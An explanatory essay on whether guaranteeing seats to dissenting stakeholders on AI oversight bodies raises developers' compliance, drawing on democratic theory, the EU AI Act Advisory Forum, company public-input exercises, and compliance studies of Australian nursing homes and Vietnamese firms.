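# Representation of dissenting stakeholders on AI oversight bodies and its effect on compliance

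## What is a dissenting seat, and what counts as compliance?

The European Union's AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum in which AI companies, researchers and civil society groups advise the European Commission on how to apply the law. In November 2026 the Forum's members elected two co-chairs, one to represent their commercial views and the other their non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The question is whether arrangements of this kind affect compliance, that is, whether AI developers become more likely to follow an oversight body's safety rules if the body has to give a place to people who oppose its majority.

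No published study appears to have measured how dissenting seats affect compliance by AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from older fields, such as workplace safety and consumer regulation. Applying it to AI requires defining both terms carefully. A "seat" can mean anything from permission to listen to the power to stop a decision, and a rise in "compliance" can mean that firms behave better or that someone weakened the requirements.

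An oversight body is any board, forum, commission or trust that sets safety rules for AI developers, advises on them or enforces them. It may belong to a state, an industry or a single company. A dissenting stakeholder is a person or group with a stake in those rules who opposes the position of whoever controls the body. Who counts as a dissenter therefore depends on who is in control. A consumer group that wants tougher testing is a dissenter on a board run by AI companies, but the companies are the dissenters on a public commission that agrees with the group.

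A guaranteed seat is a place that a law, charter or contract reserves for a named kind of member, and that the majority can neither leave empty nor fill with an ally. Few real seats fully meet this definition. *Article 67* (European Commission), the provision that establishes the EU AI Act's Advisory Forum, requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests but lets the Commission choose the members. Only five organisations, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, are named as permanent members. Places can also stand empty for a while. ECNL, a non-profit with a staff member on the Forum, complained in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the selection ended nine months after applications closed, which left civil society without a structured say on guidelines being developed in the meantime. Even a guaranteed seat cannot ensure that the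 person who holds it will dissent.

### The roles a seat can carry

A seat may let its holder give a view when asked, attend meetings, see documents, publish a dissent, vote, chair the body, or block its decisions, listed here from weakest to strongest. The European Commission's *Establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016), a decision on how the Commission's advisory groups should work, includes most of these powers and shows how much they differ.

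Under the 2016 text, the Commission can invite an outside expert for a single item on the agenda. This is consultation, because the group hears the expert's view but does not have to reply. An observer attends more regularly and may speak if the chair allows it, but cannot vote or help draft the group's advice. Access to documents matters because a member who has not read the papers can object only in general terms. The Commission's rules provide for publishing agendas, minutes and participants' submissions, with exceptions, but they also bind members to professional secrecy. On an AI body, the most useful papers would probably be test results and incident reports, and a critic who could read them but not discuss them outside the group would have little more leverage than before.

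A right to publish a dissent partly repairs that. Members of a Commission group who vote against an opinion, or abstain, may have a summary of their reasons annexed to it. The groups aim for consensus and decide by simple majority if they have to vote, so dissenters can still be outvoted, but a journalist or a court can pick up their argument later. The chair has some control over which subjects the group discusses, so it matters who picks the chair. The Commission picks the chair of its groups unless it chooses to let the members elect one, and a chair who wants the group to take up a subject still needs the agreement of Commission officials.

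A blocking minority is the smallest number of members who can stop a decision by withholding their votes. If a body has *n* members and needs *q* votes in favour to act, that number is *n* − *q* + 1. Suppose critics hold three seats on a board of nine. Under simple majority (*q* = 5), blocking takes five members, so the critics are two short. Under a two-thirds rule (*q* = 6), it takes four, so they need one ally. If the board must be unanimous, any one of them can block a decision. Blocking a decision keeps the existing rules in place, so where few binding rules exist, as has been the case for much of AI, a veto is more useful to someone who wants no new rules than to someone who wants many.

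The order of these roles is only rough, because a well-argued public dissent may do more than a vote that everyone knows will fail. The power of a seat also depends on the power of the body. The Advisory Forum writes opinions at the request of the Commission or of the AI Board, the committee of member states that helps to apply the Act, so even a unanimous Forum cannot change a rule. An ordinary vote on a board that could halt the release of a model would be worth much more than chairing a board that can only advise.

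### Critics, developers and independent experts

A critic seat is a guaranteed seat for someone who wants developers held to stricter rules, such as a trade union, a consumer group or a human rights organisation. A developer seat is a guaranteed seat for the firms that the rules bind. The Advisory Forum has room for both. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI are all members, as the Czech news site Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* reported, and ECNL counts 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members. (A commercial seat is not always a developer seat in the sense that matters most here. Bosch and Philips are members too, and what they want from the rules may differ from what OpenAI wants.)

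Developer seats and critic seats probably affect compliance in different ways. A developer with a seat helps make a rule that it must later obey. If it then complies more, this may be because it thinks the process was fair, understands the rule better, or got the rule changed into something it could accept. A critic does not have to obey the rule, so its acceptance does not directly affect compliance. A critic seat has to influence the developer from outside, for instance by making a breach easier to detect or more embarrassing. It could also backfire if a firm decides that its enemies wrote the rule and resists it harder. Evidence that developer seats raise compliance is therefore weak evidence about critic seats, and vice versa.

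A single member may not provide representation, independence and expertise all at once. Representation means speaking for a group, independence means being free of the firm under oversight, and expertise means knowing the subject. A union delegate at an AI laboratory may represent its engineers and understand its systems very well, but lack independence because the laboratory pays their salary. A retired professor of computer security may be expert and independent but represent nobody. A tenants' association whose members are screened by landlords' software can represent them and be independent of the company that makes it, but would probably need help with a technical report.

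Public advisory bodies have had to separate these qualities for practical reasons. Under the European Commission's 2016 rules, members who sit in a personal capacity must act independently and declare any interests, while members who represent an interest file no such declaration because that interest is already known. If officials find that a candidate for an independent seat has a conflict of interest, they can appoint that person as a representative instead.

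The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) describes a similar split in the United States. Federal committees include "special government employees", who must use their own best judgement, and representatives, who speak for a recognisable group such as an industry or a union. Representatives are expected to "represent a particular bias", according to the US ethics guidance in *Advisory Committee Members*. Agencies do not review representatives for conflicts of interest, so they can avoid the check by labelling an expert a representative. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended guidance to clarify that a person generally cannot represent a field of expertise, such as toxicology, and the Office of Government Ethics issued guidance in 2004. In 2008, GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* still reported signs that some agencies were using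 the category wrongly.

For AI, the EU assigns the functions to different bodies. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts alongside the Advisory Forum. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a small body that would publicly judge whether answers about who controls frontier AI are sound. The proposal reserves seats by field, including one each for AI safety research, public health or a similar field, and institutional investment. Its test of independence is who can remove a member and who pays them. This is a good test of independence, but a member from public health could pass it without representing any patients. A seat for an independent expert is also not necessarily a seat for a dissenter, since a body's independent experts could all agree with its chair.

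### Compliance, stringency and safety

Compliance is how fully a developer does what an applicable rule requires. It differs from stringency, which is how much the rule requires, and from safety, which is whether the developer's systems cause less harm or carry less risk of it.

Scholars of international law have studied these distinctions closely because states write the treaties that they must then obey. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance from effectiveness, the extent to which a rule brings about desired changes in behaviour. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect but the quotas changed almost nothing. Los Angeles, by contrast, failed for decades to meet federal air standards,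 but the number of days on which it broke the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Raustiala thinks the Clean Air Act contributed to this fall, though he allows that other factors may have too.

A regulated party that helps to write a rule can argue for one it already meets. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, recalls that the United States, in negotiations over acid rain, argued for a standard based on the best available technology. It had already installed much of that technology and would have been largely in compliance from the start. A developer with a seat would have the same reason to argue for tests that it already runs. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned in 1996 against drawing policy lessons from high compliance with treaties, because states may have agreed only to what they were going to do anyway.

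Suppose five developers face a rule that requires ten days of outside testing before they release a new model. All five already test for at least that long, so they all comply and the rule has no effect. Critics then gain seats on the oversight body, which raises the requirement to thirty days.

| Developer | Days of testing under the ten-day rule | Days of testing under the thirty-day rule | Meets the thirty-day rule? |
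|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | No |
| B | 10 | 20 | No |
| C | 10 | 25 | No |
| D | 15 | 30 | Yes |
| E | 20 | 30 | Yes |

The share of firms in compliance drops from 100 per cent to 40 per cent, even though every firm tests for longer than before and average testing rises from 13 days to 24. Anyone who looked only at the compliance rate would conclude that the critics had done damage. Scoring each firm by the share of the required days it completes gives 80 per cent, which is still a fall. If developers gained the seats instead and the body cut the requirement to five days, compliance would stay at 100 per cent even if developer A halved its testing.

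This example assumes that the new rule caused the longer tests and that longer tests make models safer. If a serious accident had frightened all five firms into testing more, the rule would explain little of the increase, and the critics' seats even less. A firm could also use the extra days to repeat tests that its model already passes, which would change its conduct but not the risk.

When a rule is vague, the parties may disagree about what counts as compliance. Meyer argues that states often use claims about non-compliance to press their own reading of a treaty, so the argument over compliance is partly an argument over what the rule should be. The same could easily happen with a rule that requires "adequate" testing. An oversight body that interprets "adequate" loosely can raise recorded compliance without any change in the laboratories, and critics on the body may spend much of their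 effort resisting such interpretations.

### Statutes, codes and company policies

AI developers face several kinds of rules, and a seat can affect compliance with each differently. A statute is a law that binds firms whether or not they agree to it. One example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities would begin enforcing from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. A code of practice is a set of commitments that firms choose to sign, often to show how they will meet a statute. About 190 organisations signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content before the corresponding legal duties took effect. In a company safety policy, a developer states what it will do voluntarily, such as which dangerous abilities it will test for and how it will respond if it finds them. A legislature can also require firms to publish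 such a policy and follow it, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force.

Raustiala points out that a majority can impose a domestic statute on a minority, whereas a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so they are tempted to set a standard they can easily meet. Codes and company policies seem more like treaties in this respect. If critics win a stricter code, reluctant firms may not sign it. Compliance among the signatories could then be excellent, even though the firms that most needed the code are not bound by it. A company writes the policy it is supposed to follow, so a developer that is about to break its own policy can rewrite it first, unless a law or an outside body prevents this.

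## Who would choose the dissenters when AI firms have no electorate?

In a parliament, voters decide who the opposition is and how many seats it holds. The opposition could take power at the next election, so a minister who ignores it may lose the ministry to it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl to argue that the threat of such a challenge does much to keep people in power responsive.

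An AI developer has nothing similar. Its shareholders vote, but usually in proportion to their shares, and they may care about quite different things from the people a model could harm. Staff elect directors in some countries, but not to represent the public. Users can cancel a subscription, while outsiders, such as a job applicant whose CV a model rejects, often have no formal link with the developer. These people aren't divided into a government and an opposition, so there is no agreed way to decide who leads the critics, how many seats they deserve, or how they could win control.

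Whoever designs the board has to choose the ratio of employee seats to user seats, and that choice largely determines which group wins. If a developer has 5,000 employees and 500 million users, and everyone has one vote, employees make up about one voter in 100,000 and will never elect anybody. If the two groups get equal numbers of seats, one employee's vote weighs as much as those of 100,000 users.

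### Who would be on the electoral roll

The most intuitive answer is the all-affected principle, which Fung (2013) defines in *The Principle of Affected Interests* as the idea that individuals should be able to influence decisions that affect them. He contrasts it with popular sovereignty, under which citizens make laws together because the laws bind them, but which helps little here because AI developers do not make laws. Fung applies the affected-interests principle to private corporations because he thinks states can no longer protect their citizens' interests through binding laws alone. He limits it to organisations that affect someone regularly or deeply, and he accepts either a direct vote or indirect influence, such as through a delegate. People would belong to many overlapping groups, which would change as the effects on them changed.

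Nobody can tell whom a decision will affect without knowing the options. Job applicants have a claim to vote when a board considers limits on automated hiring, but seem to have none if it never puts hiring on the agenda, even though that omission affects them too. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin reads the all-affected principle so expansively that nearly everyone in the world could have a claim. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but concludes that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of defining a group of voters. It is also unclear whether votes based on interests should be equal, since someone wrongly refused a loan by a model has more at stake than someone who once used it to write a poem.

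States have mostly avoided this difficulty by defining electorates by territory. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, explains that this once made sense because people who live near each other tend to interact more often, more deeply, on more matters and with more certainty. He thinks distance now matters much less, and a chatbot with users on every continent seems a clear case. But he applies the all-affected principle only to who should vote on matters that ought to be put to a vote, so accepting it would not show that AI safety rules should be decided that way.

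Political theorists call this the boundary problem. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes F. G. Whelan, who argued that democracy cannot solve it because democracy is a method for making group decisions, and the group must exist before it can vote on who belongs. Countries start with borders and lists of citizens, while an AI developer starts with a share register and a customer database, both of which leave out people who neither own shares in the company nor use its products.

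Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a general solution. She separates who should decide from how they should decide. Robert Nozick pointed out that rejected suitors are deeply affected by someone's choice of spouse but should have no say in it, and Valentini adds that job candidates do not sit on the hiring committee. She finds the all-affected principle more plausible, though still imperfect, as a guide to whose interests the deciders should consider. In her view, who should decide depends on the values behind the practice and on what is feasible.

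Her argument weakens both developers' and critics' claims to a seat. A developer is affected more than almost anyone by a ruling on whether it may release a model, but that alone does not earn it a vote, just as a job candidate does not get a vote on whether to be hired. Someone harmed by a model is owed consideration, but not necessarily a seat. But if an oversight body is meant to catch dangers that the majority would overlook, that is a reason to seat people who are likely to look for them, and it applies even without an electorate, although it does not settle which critic to choose.

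### Speaking for people who never voted

Perhaps a critic can represent people without winning their votes. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) argues that representation is something people claim, rather than a fact that elections create. In his account, a claim involves a maker, a subject, an object, a referent and an audience. Suppose an oversight board appoints a union official and announces that she speaks for office workers who fear automation. The board is the maker, and the official is the subject. She stands for the object, which is office workers as the board portrays them. The referent is the actual workforce, some of whom may like using AI. The audience might be those workers, or a regulator whom the board wants to impress.

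Members of the audience can reject the portrait, which Saward calls "reading back". He gives the example of Michael Howard, the Conservative leader at the 2005 British election, who depicted voters as deeply worried about immigration. Much of the audience did not accept the claim, as the election result showed. Office workers who disagree with the union official have no such vote, and most will probably never hear of her. Saward argues in *Making Representations* that, under certain conditions, constituents rather than theorists should judge whether a claim is acceptable. That seems right, but it is hard to apply when constituents have no way to respond.

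Saward also warns that a claim to represent people can silence them. Once a board has an official who represents workers, it can tell a freelance translator with a different complaint that it has already heard from workers. A practical safeguard would be to ask whether the people represented can replace their representative. Union members can usually vote out their leaders, but supporters of a campaign group often cannot, though they can stop giving it money.

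### Appointment, nomination, election and lot

The simplest substitute for an election is appointment by the firm or the state. Appointment is quick, and the appointing authority can insist on expertise. But if the majority chooses its own critic, appointment is the method least likely to seat a real opponent, because the majority can find someone who disagrees politely about small things. State appointment helps only when the government wants stricter rules than the developer does. Some governments reserve seats by political party, but that works because parties already exist and have known members.

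Under nomination, a law or charter lists organisations, or kinds of organisation, and each picks its own delegate. This is probably the surest way to seat an opponent, because opponents choose the delegate. But someone has to write the list, and they may leave out a new or poorly funded group. Cohen and Suzor note that public interest groups often lack money and technical expertise, and that activists have reason to be wary of consultations that are mainly for show. The developer's most determined critics might decline to nominate anyone.

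Election by staff or users would give the members a mandate. Facebook tried a version of this in 2009 and 2012, when it let users vote on changes to its governing documents. It promised to treat the result as binding if at least 30 per cent of active users took part, but turnout stayed below 1 per cent. In 2012 most voters opposed the company's proposals, one of which was to end the voting system, but Facebook ended it anyway. By then it had about a billion users, so a binding result would have needed some 300 million voters, more than twice as many as took part in that year's US presidential election.

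The low turnout may mean that users did not care, or that few knew about the vote or thought it would change anything. Either way, the threshold made every abstention count in favour of the company. Users were also voting on documents that Facebook had drafted, not choosing people who could draft something else, so the votes are only indirect evidence about elected seats. Cohen and Suzor raise the further problem that a majority of polled users may not recognise a threat that falls mainly on a minority.

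Selection by lot, or sortition, partly avoids the turnout problem because organisers can keep inviting people until the panel resembles the population. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. An authority sets a remit (the question to answer) and names a population. A representative sample, generally drawn by lot, then hears evidence, deliberates and produces a decision. An outside organisation often runs the event.

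How well a lottery or an election serves dissenters depends on how many there are. The table below is for a board of nine. In a seat-by-seat majority vote, everyone votes on every seat. Under the proportional system, voters rank the candidates, and anyone who gets just over a tenth of the vote wins a seat. The figures assume that dissenters vote together, that they accept invitations as often as everyone else, and that the draw is purely random.

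| Opponents' share of the population | Seats won by seat-by-seat majority vote | Seats assured under the proportional system | Chance that a lot seats at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0 | 1 | 68% |
| 25% | 0 | 2 | 92% |
| 35% | 0 | 3 | 98% |

Choosing members by lot is therefore quite likely to seat one opponent but unlikely to seat many. Even when 35 per cent of the population are opponents, the chance of drawing the five needed to block a decision under simple majority is only about 17 per cent. An opponent chosen this way will typically be an ordinary member of the public, with no organisation to help her read a technical report, and the other members may persuade her to change her mind. Supporters of deliberation would not necessarily object if she did so for good reasons, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants a member who will keep dissenting.

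### What AI companies have done with public input

Several AI companies have asked samples of the public what their systems should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its Claude models. The company merged duplicate principles, reworded some, and trained a research model on the result. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the model gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released to the public.

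Later exercises were larger but did not obviously give the public more power. Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies and advised OpenAI on its public-input programme, says that within a week in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Anthropic then published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. By her account, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, and the public had no part in it.

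Meta's forums involved more discussion. Its 2022 Community Forum brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI, each with over 1,000 participants from several countries. According to *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), the forums have since grown into a programme that several companies share. Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, also points to assemblies outside the companies, such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. He expects such public input to rebuild trust, but his evidence comes from government, mainly in Taiwan. Trust there rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020, while much else was also changing.

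Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, for judging how much power such exercises transfer. At L0 the company decides alone. At L1 the public makes recommendations that don't bind the company. At L2 the participants write a complete rule, which the company must adopt unless it amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. At L3 the decision is binding if it is feasible. At L4 a binding process starts automatically under set conditions, such as the planned release of a new model. At L5 the company also gives up control over when and how these processes happen.

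They put Anthropic's 2023 exercise and Meta's forums at L1. They suggest Anthropic could have reached L2 by deciding beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them. Developers have nothing to comply with at L1, because ignoring a recommendation may look bad but breaks no rule.

The scale measures the transfer of power. Ovadya and colleagues separately assess the quality of the process, including how representative it is. A body can have power without being representative, and they place the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4 although Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Neither measure shows whether any member opposes the company. If the public were content with the company, a panel could mirror the population perfectly and have binding powers, yet contain no serious critic.

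Most of these exercises are also designed to find common ground, which may make them poorly suited to finding an opposition. Cohen and Suzor argue that a consensus can hide who was left out, and that companies tend to keep control of the questions. A firm can, for example, ask the public how a chatbot should discuss religion without asking whether to release it. Landemore's own proposal, a quick worldwide consultation through the companies' chatbots followed by slower human assemblies, would face this problem in its first stage. She accepts that the AI models might flatten moral differences and that a single model's summary would be traceable only to the laboratory that built it. She suggests having several models debate the draft to record where they disagree, but concedes that a few laboratories would still control the models.

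### Should the public choose at all?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. Two of his five objections are that this demand rests on weak grounds and that wider participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt it. His view is appealing because most countries where large AI developers operate already have elected legislatures that could regulate them, and taking part in oversight takes time that people with two jobs may not have. An open process could also amplify those who are already well organised.

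Ovadya and colleagues defend participation on the grounds that governments are slow, may be undemocratic themselves, and cannot reach companies outside their borders. They think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision burdens third parties who cannot easily avoid its effects, and when the stakes justify the expense. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, add that the public helped produce the data developers use to train their models, which would give even people who never use AI some claim to influence it. *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* treats eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accepts that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

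Cohen and Suzor's answer seems more useful for designing a dissenting seat. They would add ways to challenge a company's decisions from outside, which requires that people can organise, that power inside the company is divided, and that critics have information that does not come from the company. A dissenting seat could supply some of that information. It also avoids part of Himmelreich's objection, because seating three critics does not require millions of people to take part. But it makes the legitimacy problem worse, because three people the public did not choose would have influence the public lacks.

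In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal define democratic agents as those whom others have authorised to decide on their behalf, either directly through a democratic procedure or through a body that already has such authority. Technology companies do not qualify, even if they pass on what citizens want, because nobody has authorised them to decide. At best they can be "agents of democracy", who strengthen values such as transparency but have no right to decide for others.

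The authorisation test also excludes most critics. A campaign group like AlgorithmWatch may have moral authority, and Erman and Furendal think it may already be an agent of democracy, but the public has not authorised it to decide anything. Saward might reply that the test is too narrow, since people can accept someone as speaking for them without an election. That reply would be stronger if people had a regular way to withdraw their acceptance.

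Erman and Furendal leave a way for non-governmental organisations to qualify. Under the Geneva Conventions, states gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how humanitarian law is applied, and they could delegate a similar role in AI. A legislature could therefore reserve a seat for, say, consumer organisations and let them choose who fills it. This would seat a likely opponent whose authority ultimately comes from voters. A developer that writes the same seat into its own charter cannot provide that authority, because the public never gave the developer any to delegate.

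## Does being heard make people and firms more willing to obey?

If a legislature reserves a seat for consumer organisations, the critic who fills it can trace her authority back to voters. A developer that dislikes the rules she supports may not care. The best-known reason to think it would follow them anyway is an argument about legitimacy, the belief that a body has the right to make rules that others should follow. It runs as follows:

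1. A body that hears the people concerned before it decides follows a fairer procedure than one that shuts them out.
2. People who think the procedure is fair are more likely to regard the resulting rules as legitimate.
3. People who regard a rule as legitimate obey it without anyone having to force them, even if they wanted a different rule.

A developer might agree that an oversight board gave it a fair hearing but still think that no outside board should decide when it can release a model. Or it might accept the board's authority but still break its rules because a competitor is about to launch.

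### Fairness and legitimacy in democratic theory

The philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), argues that a democratic decision is legitimate only if everyone it affects can take part in the discussion that leads to it. She also thinks inclusion improves decisions, because people in different positions know different things. But her argument is about when people ought to accept a decision. People do not always do what they ought to, so the argument gives no reason to expect that including them will make them more willing to comply.

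The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which a decision gets from people's part in making it, from output legitimacy, which it gets from solving their problems. Giving dissenters a seat mainly adds input legitimacy. It could also add output legitimacy if a critic noticed a danger the majority had missed, or reduce it if arguments delayed a testing rule until the rule was out of date. Developers may care more about output legitimacy. An AI company might respect a board of good engineers that consulted nobody more than a representative board that misunderstood its models.

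Losers' consent is the willingness of those who lost a vote to accept its result. *Losers' Consent* (Anderson et al., 2005) used voter surveys to study it across many democracies. People whose party had lost were generally less satisfied with democracy than those whose party had won, and the gap tended to be smaller where institutions gave the losers a share of power. This gives some support to guaranteeing seats for dissenters, but the surveys measured attitudes rather than compliance, and voters who are dissatisfied with democracy usually still pay their taxes. Voters can also hope to win the next election, while a developer on an oversight body with a permanent majority of critics has no similar prospect.

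### Experiments on voice and on self-chosen rules

Procedural justice is psychologists' term for how fairly authorities make decisions and treat people. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), a guide to the theory for researchers in public health law, divides it into fair decision-making, which requires voice and neutrality, and fair treatment, which requires trust and respect. A guaranteed seat provides only voice, because a board could let a critic speak at every meeting and still be biased or contemptuous.

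The voice effect is the finding that people judge a decision fairer when they could speak before it was made. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work goal. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards could no longer change the goal, but they still thought the procedure fairer than the students who couldn't comment did.

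A later laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity*, separated the chance to speak from actually speaking. Only the chance predicted how fair the students thought the procedure was. These results suggest that a board can get credit for hearing people whom it then ignores, which should worry critics. However, the students only rated fairness, and the experimenters did not test whether they would obey a law.

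In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler tried to test the remaining steps. He interviewed Chicago residents twice, about a year apart, about their dealings with the police and courts. Those who saw the authorities as more legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, and those who had experienced fair treatment tended to see the authorities as more legitimate. The repeat interviews helped Tyler check which came first. But the residents reported their own offences, and Tyler had not assigned them fair or unfair treatment at random. Someone raised to respect the law, for example, might both think well of the police and obey the speed limit.

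Economists have tested obedience more directly by letting people choose their own rules. In an experiment that Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld published in 2006, members of small groups decided how much of their money to put into a common pool that benefited them all. The experimenters tested a fine for holding money back, but it was so small that people still earned more by keeping their money and paying the fine. The fine did little when the experimenters imposed it, but groups that voted for it contributed much more.

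Groups that vote for a fine may contain more cooperative people to begin with. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman accounted for this in a 2010 study. Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, and voted on whether to penalise cheating. A computer then ignored some of the votes at random and imposed an outcome. Among players who had voted the same way, the penalty increased cooperation more when it came from the vote than when it came from the computer.

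This is good evidence that choosing a rule can make people more willing to follow it. But the subjects had equal votes on a rule that bound all of them. That most resembles an industry body whose member firms vote on their own safety rules. A developer on an advisory forum has far less control, and a developer that critics have outvoted did not choose the rule.

### Nursing homes in Australia

Firms may respond differently from students. A company can have a legal department, a budget for fines and a duty to its shareholders, and the manager who feels respected may not be the one who decides whether to comply. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) describe their study, *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, as the first quantitative test of the theory on organisations.

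Australian government inspectors rated nursing homes on 31 standards, such as those on health care, privacy and safety. They returned to 341 homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later. After the second inspection, the directors of nursing, who ran the homes, rated their agreement with statements about the inspectors, such as that the inspectors were consistent, respected the directors' rights and took notice of what the directors told them. Makkai and Braithwaite then checked whether homes whose directors answered more favourably had improved more. Their main analysis covered 192 homes.

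The overall fairness score did not predict improvement, but one component of it, called control, did. Homes improved more when their directors felt that they had been able to put their point of view and had influenced the ratings. The study therefore supports the claim that having a voice raises compliance, but not the broader claim that fair procedures do. Directors' satisfaction with the inspection programme had a correlation of 0.54 with the overall fairness score but was almost unrelated to the ratings their homes received. So an AI developer that praises its oversight body is not necessarily following the body's rules.

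Even the result on control is uncertain. The directors gave their opinions after the second inspection, so a good rating may have convinced some of them that the inspectors had listened. Directors with more influence might also have talked the inspectors into higher ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite doubt this because independent inspectors rated the same homes almost identically, but they call for experiments to establish what causes what. Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, found that inspectors' trust was also associated with improved compliance, but the direction of cause is uncertain there too, since inspectors probably trust homes that are already doing well.

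Most of the directors respected the inspectors, so fairness might matter more in an industry that distrusts its regulator. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of an American nursing home association as saying that an owner who resented a fine would take the money from food or medical supplies. An AI company that resented a fine could similarly take the money from its safety team's budget, which would make its models more dangerous.

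### Chemical factories in Vietnam

About twenty years later, Malesky and Taussig ran the experiment that Makkai and Braithwaite had wanted. *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* describes their work with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government. The labour ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. Researchers randomly assigned 1,200 firms to three groups, visited them, and returned about 13 months later with chemical safety experts.

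| Group | What the firm received at the first visit | Firms at first visit | Firms at second visit | Average share of clauses met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A video about the chamber's work | 388 | 265 | 36% |
| Informed | The draft regulation and a video explaining it | 295 | 205 | 35% |
| Invited to comment | The same, plus questions on each clause's cost, quality and need for improvement | 517 | 360 | 40% |

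Firms that only received information complied no more than the control group, so the invited firms probably did not comply more just because they knew the rule. Malesky and Taussig put the effect of the invitation at 5.5 percentage points, after adjusting for firms' size, sector and location and the chief executive's sex. An easier rule cannot explain the difference either, because the final regulation applied to all three groups. The ministry had changed several clauses between drafts, for instance cutting the minimum distance between welding and a chemical store from 20 metres to 15.

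Malesky and Taussig also asked firms whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose from 49.8 to 73.4 per cent among the invited firms and from 52.4 to 69.2 per cent among the rest, so it rose 6.8 points more among those invited. They treat this as a measure of legitimacy, but it seems closer to a measure of competence, which may be why it could influence even a firm with no interest in democracy.

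The most convincing result is that invited firms were about nine percentage points more likely to let the experts inspect their factories. Of the firms at the second visit, 38 per cent refused. Malesky and Taussig consider this their most reliable test, although their preregistered plan did not list it as a measure of compliance. If the same held for AI, a developer with a seat on an oversight body might be more willing to let outsiders test its models, which would be valuable where nobody can compel it to.

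It is less clear whether the factories became safer. The researchers scored every firm that refused an inspection as meeting none of the clauses. Firms that allowed one met 61 per cent on average, so letting the experts into nine more factories in every hundred would by itself raise the average score by about 5.5 points, the whole estimated effect. Malesky and Taussig calculate that the effect remains statistically significant only if the firms that refused met less than about a third of the clauses, and disappears if they met about 60 per cent. It is plausible that the firms that refused had something to hide. In districts where inspectors got into more than 80 per cent of factories, the estimate was about the same size, but it covered only 207 firms and could have been due to chance.

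The invitation worked even when firms said nothing useful. Only 28 per cent made a comment that could have helped to change the regulation, and the effect did not shrink when Malesky and Taussig excluded those firms, along with similar firms in the other groups. This fits the finding that students valued the chance to speak whether or not they used it.

However, Malesky and Taussig (2017), in *The danger of not listening to firms*, found that taking part raised compliance only among firms that saw the government as responsive. Firms that took part and saw no response were less likely to comply than firms that had not taken part. The consultation may not have caused this lower compliance, since firms that already despised the government might both call it unresponsive and ignore its rules. If it did, giving a developer a seat on a forum whose opinions go unanswered could be worse than giving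 it no seat.

The Vietnamese result may not apply well to the largest AI developers. It was strongest among small and medium-sized firms, which had little other access to policymakers. A company whose executives already meet ministers probably won't feel much more heard from having another seat. Small developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, are a closer match. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses the worry that hobbyists could not follow rules designed for corporate laboratories. Giving these developers a seat might raise compliance by making the rules possible to follow, regardless of whether they saw the body as legitimate.

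### Does fairness cause obedience?

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that research had not shown that fair treatment by the police makes people obey the law. Studies had repeatedly found that people who think the police treat them fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate and to obey the law. But the same pattern would appear if something else, such as upbringing, produced all three.

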